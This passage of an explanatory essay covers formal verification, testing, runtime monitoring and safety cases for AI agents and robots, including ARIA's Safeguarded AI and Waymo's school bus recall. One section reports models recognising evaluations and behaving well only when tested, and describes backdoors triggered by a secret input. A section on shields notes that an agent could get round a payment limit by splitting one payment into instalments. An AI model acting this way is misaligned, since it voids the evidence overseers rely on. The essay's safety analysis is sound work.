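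Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, another of the 17 authors, had gone further in a 2023 paper subtitled *The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They argued that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, so people should run only systems that come with proofs that they meet their safety requirements. Computer chips would check the proofs and block anything without one. Other equipment would have similar safeguards, such as a DNA-making machine that would produce a sequence only with a proof that the sequence was safe for people.

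A theorem about an agent guarantees a property ψ only if its assumptions φ hold. Intelligence can't overcome the theorem, but a more capable agent may find more ways to make the assumptions false. For example, a proof that a program can't send data over a network doesn't rule out the program persuading someone to copy the data by hand.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In the 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that supporters of formal verification claim too much for it in AI safety, though he says he quite likes it. He maintains Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool with roughly a million users.

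One of his objections is that model weights are impossible to reason about. Even a small language model is far beyond what verification tools can handle, and tools that treat rounded numbers as exact are analysing a different system from the real one. The competition results suggest that both points still held in 2026, although the tools have improved.

Supporters reasonably reply that nobody needs to verify the weights if a trusted checker can verify what the AI produces, as with Claude's proofs about open-source libraries. Similarly, engineers can use a simple, verified controller to override an unverified one. How the AI reached its answer doesn't matter as long as people can specify what a good answer is.

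Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the world model is harder to answer. He thinks Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time working out directly which dangers they face and what might prevent them.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on whether the world model is accurate. Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the model, the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the overall guarantee is only that the chance of harm is at most about 1%. Improving the proof to one in a billion would make almost no difference. The proposal includes several models and an allowance for the unknown to address this, but the size of that allowance is a judgement about the world that no proof can supply.

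Hatfield-Dodds uses the DNA machine as his example. He says that proving a sequence is safe for people would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what all of human DNA does. Simulating the effects isn't realistic either. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell chosen for its simplicity, while a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells.

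Supporters could respond with a more cautious specification that allows the machine to make only DNA sequences on an approved list. This would need no simulation, and engineers could plausibly prove that the software never departs from the list. However, the machine would refuse every new sequence, including useful ones. The proof would be valuable because it would make the machine hard to misuse, but biologists would still need experiments to determine whether the approved sequences are harmless.

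Omohundro answers critics in a similar way. He agrees that arbitrary systems can't be verified and says engineers should design systems that can be. He adds that physics is well understood at everyday scales and that each branch of engineering has its own tested models and design rules. He focuses on protecting infrastructure from hostile AI through software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, and hardware that runs only approved programs. He expects AI to make such proofs easy to produce.

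That expectation has held up well for software, as the proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries show. It has held up less well for claims about effects on other systems. To prove that an agent's messages will never harm another company's computers, an engineer would need a description of those computers, including any undiscovered bugs that an ordinary sequence of requests might trigger. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet also can't tell whether the model that answers is the one the proof describes. Special hardware could help, but somebody would have to inspect it.

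Hatfield-Dodds also criticises a third proposal, which is to build verified tools instead of general agents. He favours verified software but doubts that it will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks the distinction between a tool and an agent is fragile, because a user can write a simple loop that asks the tool for the best next action, carries it out automatically, and repeats.

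Both sides think verified software is worth having and accept that a proof relies on its model. They disagree about how many of the dangers from AI depend on things that people can model well, such as chips or cryptographic protocols, and how many depend on biology, markets and human minds. All the proofs so far cover things that people can model well. That supports Omohundro's plans for infrastructure, but not the claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI.

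### What the Safeguarded AI programme has produced

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed and directed it. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help check other AI systems before they could act in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme's success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical domain.

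ARIA had intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for this. In November 2025 it decided to focus the programme on the mathematical tools instead. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models were improving so quickly that specialised ones no longer seemed the best use of the money. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes the new aim as an open-source toolkit that lets "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified work much faster and on a larger scale.

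The applications have changed too. According to a 2026 update to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first ones will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and the programme still has to turn its tools into open, usable infrastructure. ARIA says the core mission is the same. But engineers already had good formal models of software and chips, whereas power grids and clinical trials are much closer to the physical and social problems that critics said would be hard to model.

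This decision seems sensible, and it partly reflects success, since ordinary AI models had become good enough at proof that special ones were unnecessary. It also postpones the hardest test of the programme's original idea. None of the large software proofs of 2026 is about how a general AI agent will behave.

### When the system can recognise a test

Nobody can yet prove much about general agents, so developers rely on testing them. This testing has the usual problems, including the lack of a typical task to sample, and general agents add a new one.

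Unlike the warehouse robot's braking function, which behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, a language model can sometimes detect from its input that it is being tested. The scenario may be too neat, the names obviously invented, or the opportunity to misbehave suspiciously convenient. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the worst case, in which a system detects features that occur only in the test environment and behaves well there to pass the evaluation. They observe that experiments have trouble ruling this out, because any experiment assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use.

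Since 2025, AI developers and outside evaluators have reported that some leading models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and that models can often distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. In some experiments, models behaved worse when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested. The rates vary widely with the model and the design of the test. A count of models that mention the test also misses any that recognise it without mentioning it.

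Test recognition can greatly weaken a safety claim. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 tests without serious misbehaviour would support a claim that an agent misbehaves less than once in 1,000 tasks. But if the agent recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only 300 of them are informative about ordinary use, and they support only a claim of less than once in 100. The developers would need 30,000 tests without serious misbehaviour to support the original claim. They can't calculate how many tests they need if they don't know what share the agent recognises, and if it recognises every test, no number of tests can support the claim.

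This can happen without the agent scheming. It may have learned during training that certain kinds of scenario call for extra care, much as a driver slows down on seeing a police car. The developers' claim is equally wrong either way, but deliberate deception would be harder to fix because the agent would have a reason to resist better tests.

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real tasks and by giving the agent working tools instead of obvious imitations. This helps, but tests of dangerous behaviour can only be so realistic, because developers cannot, for example, give an agent control of a real power station to see whether it would sabotage it. More capable agents may also get better at spotting the remaining differences between tests and real use, so a test that worked on an older model may not work on a newer one.

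Hidden triggers are even harder to test for. Dalrymple and colleagues note that somebody could tamper with a model so that it misbehaves only on a secret input. They add that cryptographic methods could make the tampering very hard to detect without knowing that input. If the input were a 20-character password, a tester picking inputs at random would have almost no chance of guessing it, and the model would behave perfectly in every test.

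Because of difficulties like these, some institutions now put less weight on approval before release. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI. The agency says the proof supports a security model in which developers continuously monitor and update AI systems.

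## What can be checked while the system is in operation?

Robotics researchers monitored machines in operation long before standards agencies recommended doing so for AI. Their most precise method is *runtime verification*, in which a program, called a monitor, checks a system's current run against a formal specification. The monitor doesn't need a model of everything the system might do, so engineers can use it on systems too complicated to prove correct, including ones with learned components.

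### Turning a rule into a monitor

Suppose that once the warehouse robot detects an obstacle, it must not accelerate until the path is clear. An engineer first writes this rule in temporal logic:

always (obstacle → (no acceleration until clear))

If the path never clears, the robot can satisfy the rule by never accelerating again.

A tool then converts the formula into a state machine with three states. The machine starts in "free". An obstacle moves it to "waiting", and a clear path moves it back. If the robot accelerates while the machine is in "waiting", the machine moves to "violated" and stays there. As the robot works, its software sends each event to the monitor, which updates its state and returns a verdict.

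| Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Robot accelerates | Free | No violation so far |
| Obstacle detected | Waiting | No violation so far |
| Robot brakes | Waiting | No violation so far |
| Path clear | Free | No violation so far |
| Obstacle detected | Waiting | No violation so far |
| Robot accelerates | Violated | Rule broken |

The monitor stores only its current state, so it needs no more memory after a year than after a minute.

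On a ROS robot, the events can be the messages that components send each other. In *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) describe using ROSMonitoring to create monitors that observe these messages. They say monitors are usually easy to generate, especially if engineers have already modelled or verified the system, because the monitor is then almost a by-product.

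Some monitors return a margin instead of only a pass or fail. For the rule that d stays above zero, the margin could be the smallest distance so far on each trip. If it shrank from 30 centimetres to 5 over a month, the owner would know to inspect the brakes before anything went wrong. *IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) includes a monitor of this kind in a set of tools for designing ground robots. It combines the monitor with formal proof and simulated trials, partly because monitoring alone can't constrain the design.

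### What one run can't settle

A monitor's verdict covers only the run it has observed. If the robot's braking function has the faulty 1.2-metre threshold, a monitor for the correct rule detects no violation until the robot takes a reading between 1.2 and 1.3075 metres and accelerates. The robot might complete several trips before that happens.

For some rules, observing a running system can show only that the rule was broken, or only that it was satisfied. A single collision refutes "d is always above zero", but no finite run can confirm it, because the robot might still collide with something later. One delivery confirms "the robot eventually makes a delivery", but no amount of idle time refutes it, since a delivery could still follow.

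No finite run can prove or disprove "always eventually a delivery", the liveness property from the synthesis example, because a robot that has made a thousand deliveries might stop for good, and one that has made none for a year might start again. Engineers therefore add a deadline, such as at least one delivery every ten minutes. A monitor can detect a violation after ten minutes without a delivery, but this rule is stricter than the original. If somebody blocks the aisle for 11 minutes, the monitor will raise an alarm even though the robot is working properly.

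Secrecy is difficult to check for a different reason. A program keeps a secret if an outsider would observe the same behaviour whatever the secret was. This depends on several possible runs, so watching a single run generally can't establish it. The seL4 team could prove such a property because a proof covers all possible runs.

### Taking control before it is too late

A monitor for "the distance d is always above zero" raises its first alarm at the moment of collision. To prevent the collision, engineers have to monitor a condition that fails earlier and connect the monitor to a component that can intervene.

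The *simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have proved safe. The complex controller normally drives the robot. A decision module checks the robot's state in every cycle and gives control to the simple controller if waiting longer could make a collision unavoidable.

For the warehouse robot, the complex controller might be a neural network that plans fast routes, and the simple one applies the brakes. At 2 m/s the network can keep control while the pallet is at least 1.3075 metres away. The proof has to cover the decision module and the brakes, but not the network. Engineers therefore don't need to know how the network chooses its routes to guarantee that the robot won't hit the pallet.

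The guarantee depends on the decision module having a reliable distance reading. If the reading comes from the camera network in the previous section, one wrong estimate can cause errors in both the planner and the module that is supposed to check the planner. A separate laser sensor would avoid that. The system also needs a safe fallback. The warehouse robot can stop, but a drone can't stop its motors in mid-air, and a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger.

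*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the simplex architecture for robots and vehicles that use large AI models. In this design, the models help with perception and planning but don't directly control the machine. Test results set the thresholds for switching, and formal verification supplies the monitors and safety limits. The paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't provide evidence of how often such a system would prevent an accident.

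A *shield* checks each action before it takes effect and replaces only the unsafe ones. Engineers can compute a shield with the two-player game used for synthesis. The tool finds the states from which the robot can always avoid a collision, and the shield permits any action that is certain to keep the robot in those states. With a pallet ahead, the shield might block acceleration but let the planner steer into an empty side aisle, whereas a simplex system would take over completely and brake.

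Developers can put shields on general AI agents too, but only for rules they can state in terms of the agent's actions. For example, a shield could block an agent from making any payment above $1,000. The agent could still pay a $5,000 bill in five instalments, so the developers would also need to limit the daily total. A rule against defrauding people would be much harder to enforce, because whether a payment is fraudulent depends on facts that the shield can't read from the payment.

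### Checking the assumptions behind the proof

The shield and the simplex switch rely on the same assumptions as the original proof, including that the brakes deliver 2 m/s². *ModelPlex*, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, generates monitors that check whether a real machine still behaves like the model in its proof. It uses the hybrid program to derive a condition on two successive sensor readings, and proves that the model allows any change between readings that satisfy this condition. As long as the readings satisfy it, the safety theorem applies to what the machine has done so far.

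In the model, the warehouse robot brakes from speed v to speed w over a distance s according to v² − w² = 2bs, where b is the braking deceleration, set at 2 m/s². On a dry floor, one cycle of braking from 2 m/s reduces the speed to 1.8 m/s over 0.19 metres, and both sides of the equation equal 0.76. On a wet floor where the brakes deliver only 1 m/s², the speed falls to 1.9 m/s over 0.195 metres. The left side is then 0.39 and the right side is 0.78, so the monitor reports that the robot no longer matches its model.

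The robot can now recompute its braking rule with b = 1. At 1.3075 metres from the pallet, the highest speed at which it may accelerate is the solution of

v²/2 + 0.2v + 0.01 = 1.3075

which is about 1.42 m/s. If it brakes immediately, it can stop from speeds of up to 1.62 m/s, but it is travelling at 2 m/s.

The robot can detect the weak brakes only by using them. If it first brakes 1.3075 metres from the pallet, the monitor raises the alarm a tenth of a second later, but the brakes are already fully on and nothing else can slow the robot. It hits the pallet at about 1.2 m/s. To stop from 2 m/s on the wet floor, it would have had to start braking 2 metres away.

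One remedy is to test the brakes briefly at the start of each aisle, when the pallet is still far away. That would reveal worn brakes or a floor that is wet throughout, but not a patch of oil just in front of the pallet. Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso suggest predictive monitors for cases when detection would come too late. For example, a drone's monitor can use a battery model to predict whether the drone has enough charge to finish its mission and return. If the monitor only detected a nearly empty battery, the drone might already be too far from base to get back.

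Sensor noise delays the warning further. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.05 m/s, braking strength estimated from two readings 0.1 seconds apart can be wrong by 1 m/s², which is too much for the monitor to reliably distinguish a wet floor from a dry one. With readings 0.5 seconds apart, the error falls to 0.2 m/s², but the robot covers nearly 0.9 metres in that time. Engineers have to choose between false alarms and later warnings.

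The monitor can also miss an error that barely affects the relation it checks. Suppose the distance readings arrive a tenth of a second late, as in the earlier integration fault. When the robot accelerates from 2 m/s, the next reading falls by 0.2 metres instead of the predicted 0.205. A practical monitor would have to ignore a difference of 5 millimetres. If each reading includes the time it was taken, a simpler monitor can detect the delay immediately by comparing that time with the clock.

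In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose giving a machine a description of how each of its parts should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second slows to 10, the machine can tell that something is wrong and rely on other sensors. They acknowledge that it is often harder to detect a sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration.

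### Two robots with ROSMonitoring

The debris-removal robot used monitors from ROSMonitoring, and testing it on hardware revealed problems that simulation had missed. According to Farrell and colleagues, the researchers wrote the robot's requirements with FRET, a tool that accepts a restricted form of English with a precise meaning in temporal logic. The monitors caught the injected faults, which shows that the method works on a real robot. The result is weaker evidence about unanticipated faults, because people chose the injected ones in advance.

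In the second study, the researchers used a robotics competition organised by NIST, in which a robot hanging from an overhead gantry works near a person in a simulated warehouse. ROSMonitoring checked whether the robot kept the separation distance derived from standards for robots that work alongside people. In their summary of the study, Farrell and colleagues don't report how many violations the monitor found, so the study mainly shows that engineers can add such a check to a realistic robot.

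Developers estimate these distances before a robot goes into use, but Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso note that the robot may still come too close to somebody in practice. The three researchers would also use monitors to detect signs of a cyberattack, or to check whether a robot's movement software took it where it was supposed to go.

### What an update does to old evidence

When developers change a system, they have to work out which proofs and tests still apply. The table gives examples for the warehouse robot.

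| Change | What still holds | What developers must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Control cycle shortened from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds | The theorem, which covers every cycle length | The threshold, now about 1.152 metres at 2 m/s, and the timing tests |
| New brake pads | The theorem and any proof about the code | Brake measurements and tests of the whole robot |
| Braking function rewritten | The theorem about the braking rule | The proof that the code follows the rule, and the unit tests |
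| Camera network retrained | The braking proof, if the distance readings still meet their contract | Every proof and test of the network |
| New route planner | The braking proof | Integration tests and any proof that loads arrive |

Modular proofs limit the work because each component relies only on the contracts of the others. If the developers replace the distance sensor, they have to show that the new one never reports more than the true distance, but they don't have to redo the proof of the braking rule.

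Regression tests are less selective, but developers can cut the work by rerunning only the tests that depend on the changed code. Some tests will fail even though the program is right. For example, with the shorter cycle, the robot can safely accelerate at 1.25 metres, so the old test that expects "brake" there will fail. The developers have to consult the specification to decide whether to fix the program or the test.

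A robot that keeps learning can change without a new release, which is when its developers would repeat these checks. Suppose it continually updates its estimate of how strong its brakes are. Nobody has to prove the braking theorem again, because it covers every positive value of b, but the estimate must never exceed the true value. After months on a dry floor, the robot might settle on 2.2 m/s². If the brakes then deliver only 2 m/s² and the robot starts braking at the last moment its rule allows, it hits the pallet at 30% of its initial speed. Engineers could let the estimate fall automatically but require a person to approve any increase.

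Continued training of a neural network is harder to handle because each weight adjustment produces a slightly different network, so old test results describe a network that is no longer in use. Developers can instead collect data from the robots, retrain the network offline and test it before the next release. They can also let it learn within a simplex system, whose proof doesn't depend on the planner. The simplex system protects the pallet, but the robot could still become worse at delivering loads.

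### Waymo and the school buses

When a school bus in Texas stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers must stop and stay stopped. Like the warehouse robot's rule, this one forbids moving off until the way is clear. In September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars began to break the school bus rule after a software update.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on.

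Waymo traced the fault to the new predictions, not to a change in the older feature, so tests of that feature alone could have kept passing. An integration test with both parts and a stopped school bus would have had a much better chance of catching the fault.

Waymo's field monitoring identified the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That month, Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing an increase in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

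Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations, for events between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded more incidents than that. It listed 19 in a letter that asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about the letter. By late January 2026 the district's count had reached 23. A spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the violations had continued after the recall.

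NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these later cases. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published this preliminary account in March.

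In this case the car stopped, asked for help and received the wrong answer, so the immediate trigger was different from the recalled fault. A shield that enforced the school bus rule might not have helped either, because it would have let the car go if it had relied on the assistant's answer about the bus's signals.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

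Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but the weekly rate may still have fallen. Eight weeks passed from the first known case to the end of the installation, and almost 51 more passed before the new inquiry. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole period and the weekly rate had stayed the same, about 86% of them would have come after the fix. If only 51% did, the weekly rate fell by about 84%. Long school holidays complicate the comparison. The actual rate can't be worked out from the public filing because NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

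Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. It received 12 in autumn 2025, and at that rate it would have received about 30 during the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. If the company's statement is right, chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. But citations undercount violations, since the first known violation, on 22 September, didn't lead to one.

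## How are proofs and tests combined to approve a system for use?

Before a robot or driverless car goes into service, its makers usually have to convince someone, such as a regulator or customer, that it is safe. Neither proofs nor tests are usually enough alone, so engineers use each to check what the other can't.

### Testing that the code matches the proved design

A synthesis tool generates an abstract design that provably meets its specification. Another tool then translates the design into code, and a mistake in the translation would make the proof useless. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, consider such a code generator hard or even infeasible to verify, so they test the code it produces. Kress-Gazit and colleagues consider this kind of testing particularly important when a guarantee depends on a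 model being correct.

One example is a factory cell in which a person and a robot arm share a workbench and a spot welder. A *safety supervisor* monitors the cell for three dangerous situations, such as the person standing near the active welder. When it detects one, it makes the cell safe and then lets work resume. Each situation can be inactive, active or mitigated, so the supervisor has at most 3³ = 27 states. A tool selects the supervisor's behaviour using a probabilistic model of the cell, and a model checker confirms that the risk stays within a stated limit. Software then translates the selected behaviour into C++ code and, separately, into a much simpler state machine that serves as the test oracle.

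The researchers derive a *complete* test suite from the state machine. A suite is complete if every program that behaves differently from the state machine fails at least one test, and every program that behaves the same passes them all. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) points out that no finite suite is complete for all possible programs, because someone can always construct a faulty program that passes. Completeness therefore requires an assumption about which faults are possible, usually a limit on the number of states in the program.

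A small supervisor for the warehouse robot illustrates why the limit matters. It has two states, "free" and "waiting", and three inputs: an obstacle, a clear path, and a request from the planner to accelerate. It allows requests when free and blocks them when waiting. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) gives the formula for a standard recipe called the W-method. The tester brings the program to each state, tries every input there, and then checks which state the program has reached. For this supervisor, the recipe produces five tests:

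- request, request
- clear, request
- obstacle, obstacle, request
- obstacle, clear, request
- obstacle, request, request

Any program with at most two states that passes all five tests behaves exactly like the design. Suppose the code clears its record of the obstacle after blocking two requests. This fault requires a third state, and the code still passes every test because none contains a third request after an obstacle. If the engineers allow for one extra state, the recipe produces 15 tests, one of which catches the fault. Each further state triples the number, so allowing for ten extra states requires about 295,000 tests.

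Gleirscher and Peleska use a newer method that needs far fewer tests. They don't have to guess the number of states because they can read the code. They use static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to confirm that the code has as many states as the design.

They also check that each condition in the code matches the one in the design. Without this check, the suite could miss the warehouse robot's faulty 1.2-metre threshold, because it tries only one value from each range of values that the design treats the same way. If both checks succeed, passing the suite amounts to a proof that the code and the design behave the same. This is an exception to the rule that testers can only sample the behaviour of a component with memory.

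The test tools could also hide a fault, as IronFleet's build tool did when its prover crashed. Gleirscher and Peleska therefore create mutants, which are altered versions of the code, and confirm that the test suite catches every mutant that behaves differently from the original. They describe the method as work in progress and illustrate it with a single factory cell.

These tests can't reveal a fault in the design itself. A synthesis tool establishes *realizability*, which means only that some controller can meet the specification. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a synthesised robot supervisor can still contain traps, and recommends auditing and testing it after synthesis.

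### Three methods, one robot

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) checked a robot in three ways and investigated why the results disagreed. The robot, BERT 2 at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, holds out a table leg to a person and releases it only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. The researchers wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory.

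The first check used a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a model is to meet a requirement. It gave a success rate of 99.9995%. A simulator running the robot's real control code gave 80%. The simulated robot kept dropping the leg, which the model did not allow for.

The simulator was wrong too, predicting too many drops because it used default values for some physical properties of the robot and the leg. When the real robot picked up and carried the leg 100 times, it dropped it only three times. Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, and in the other ten failures a sensor missed the person's pull or hand.

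Adding the measured sensor errors to the model hardly changed its success rate, because the model let the robot keep reading its sensors until all three were right. But the error rates had been measured per handover, not per reading. When the researchers allowed only one reading of each sensor per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Including dropped legs reduced it to 88.2%, and including a rare software crash reduced it to 88.0%.

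They had discovered the crash in the simulator. After correcting the simulator's physics, they ran 500 simulated handovers, of which 87.8% succeeded. In one, the control code crashed because it couldn't connect to the motion planner in time and nobody had written code to handle that problem. The 100 physical trials could easily have missed such a rare fault.

The final figures of 88.0%, 87.8% and 88% are not fully independent, because the researchers had adjusted the model and the simulator to fit the experiment. The model's figure is little more than the product of the measured success rates for each step. Also, 88 successes in 100 trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 94%. That is enough to conclude that the robot misses the factory target, but the study's most useful results are the mistakes that the disagreements exposed.

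The researchers also checked other requirements, without trying to reconcile the results.

| Requirement | Model checker | Simulation | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hand over the leg if the person isn't ready | Always met | Met in 53 of 53 runs | Never arose |
| Hand over the leg if the person is ready | 88.0% | Met in 446 of 446 runs | Met in 88 of 98 runs |
| Start at restricted speed | Not modelled | Met in 437 of 500 runs | Met in 78 of 98 runs |
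| Move slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | Never arose | Met in 90 of 90 runs |

The simulator's perfect score for handing over the leg came from a poor test oracle. The oracle treated a person as ready only if the sensors reported it, so a sensor error could never count as a failure. In the experiment, people judged readiness by watching the volunteers and found ten failures.

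The proof that the robot never hands the leg to an unready person is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on a model in which the person is always ready and the sensors never wrongly report readiness. The experiment couldn't test the sensor assumption, because every volunteer was ready every time.

### The safety case

Someone has to decide whether results like these are good enough to put a robot to work, and developers in many industries present their evidence for that decision in a *safety case*. For driverless cars, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

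The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "the robot will not hit a pallet in this warehouse", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the warehouse robot, the main claims might be:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The braking rule keeps d above zero if the assumptions hold | Proof about the model |
| The code follows the braking rule | Proof about the code, or a complete test suite |
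| The brakes deliver at least the assumed deceleration | Brake tests on the wettest floor the robot will use |
| The distance reading never exceeds the true distance | Sensor tests in different light and at different ranges |
| No more than 0.1 seconds pass between decisions | Timing analysis and tests on the robot's own computer |
| Somebody will find out if an assumption stops being true | Tests of the runtime monitor with deliberately injected faults |

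If the engineers are 99% sure of each of these six claims, and their doubts are independent, they are only about 94% sure of all six. Extending the proof would raise that figure only slightly, because most of the doubt is about brakes, sensors and timing.

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects claims to the reasoning and evidence behind them. Farrell and colleagues describe a project that used it for an underwater pipe-inspection vehicle. The researchers verified both neural networks that interpret sonar images and aspects of the complete control system, and also used simulation and runtime monitoring.

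Webster and colleagues cite advice to keep the safety argument separate from a *confidence argument*, which gives the reasons for trusting the evidence. For the robot, engineers would cite the brake tests in the safety argument, then explain in the confidence argument who carried out the tests, how accurate the instruments were, and why the test floor was wet enough.

A safety case can still omit a danger that its writers never considered. The first Bristol model assumed that the gripper would hold the leg, so a safety case based only on that model would have contained no claim about the gripper. Reviewers therefore have to look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

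### When aviation accepts a proof instead of a test

Aviation has unusually explicit rules on replacing tests with proof. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets objectives for developers, with more for software whose failure could do more harm. Developers normally meet many of these by running tests based on the requirements. DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, lets them use formal proof for some of these instead. Developers who use proof must write in a notation with a precise meaning, justify the claim that their method never accepts a false property, and state and justify every assumption.

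If the braking function were flight software, a proof that it returns "brake" at every distance below the threshold could replace its unit tests for that requirement. In place of MC/DC, DO-333 would require the developers to show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains nothing unintended.

Developers must still test the software on the type of computer the aircraft uses, because a proof about source code doesn't cover the hardware. For the proof to apply to the compiled program, they must also show that the compiler preserved the proven property. The developers of Line 14 similarly replaced unit tests with proof but still tested the whole system.

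### Three standards for road vehicles

Carmakers use several voluntary standards, and three are especially relevant to driverless cars.

| Standard | Main concern | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electronics and software | Hazard analysis, reviews and tests, with formal verification as an option |
| ISO 21448 | Danger from a system that has no fault but can't cope with a situation | Analysis and tests of known dangerous scenarios, and a search for unknown ones |
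| UL 4600 | Whether the safety case for an autonomous vehicle is complete and well supported | Any suitable mixture of proof, tests and operating data |

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in cars, such as a brake controller that crashes. It grades risks from A to D and strongly recommends tests based on the requirements at every grade. It recommends formal verification only at grades C and D, as one method among several. A carmaker can therefore comply without proving anything, but is very unlikely to comply without testing.

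ISO 21448 covers cases such as a camera that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Proof can help with known scenarios, as it did for the steering networks that Ghalan and colleagues verified for fog and low sun. Proof can't reveal scenarios missing from its model, so developers also need road tests and data from vehicles in use.

UL 4600 lists what a safety case has to cover and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no mileage target or pass mark. It is the easiest of the three to fit a proof into, though developers have to defend the proof's assumptions like any other claim.

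### The UN and EU rules

Governments have now adopted a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted twice because countries belong to two separate agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a country can approve a vehicle for sale in the other member countries without further controls. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the other agreement. An official expected the new rules to take effect in January 2027, so manufacturers can't yet use them to get a car approved.

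The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must still test its vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A proof can therefore support the safety case but can't replace these tests.

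The draft rules require the vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is a stricter comparison than the one in Waymo's safety data, where the human figures include drunk and careless drivers. It is also harder to measure, since nobody records crashes separately for competent and careful drivers.

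Reviewers will have to use their judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. This matters more under the 1958 agreement, because one country's approval lets a vehicle into many others. The UN group has been preparing guidance on how to interpret the rules, which could reduce such differences.

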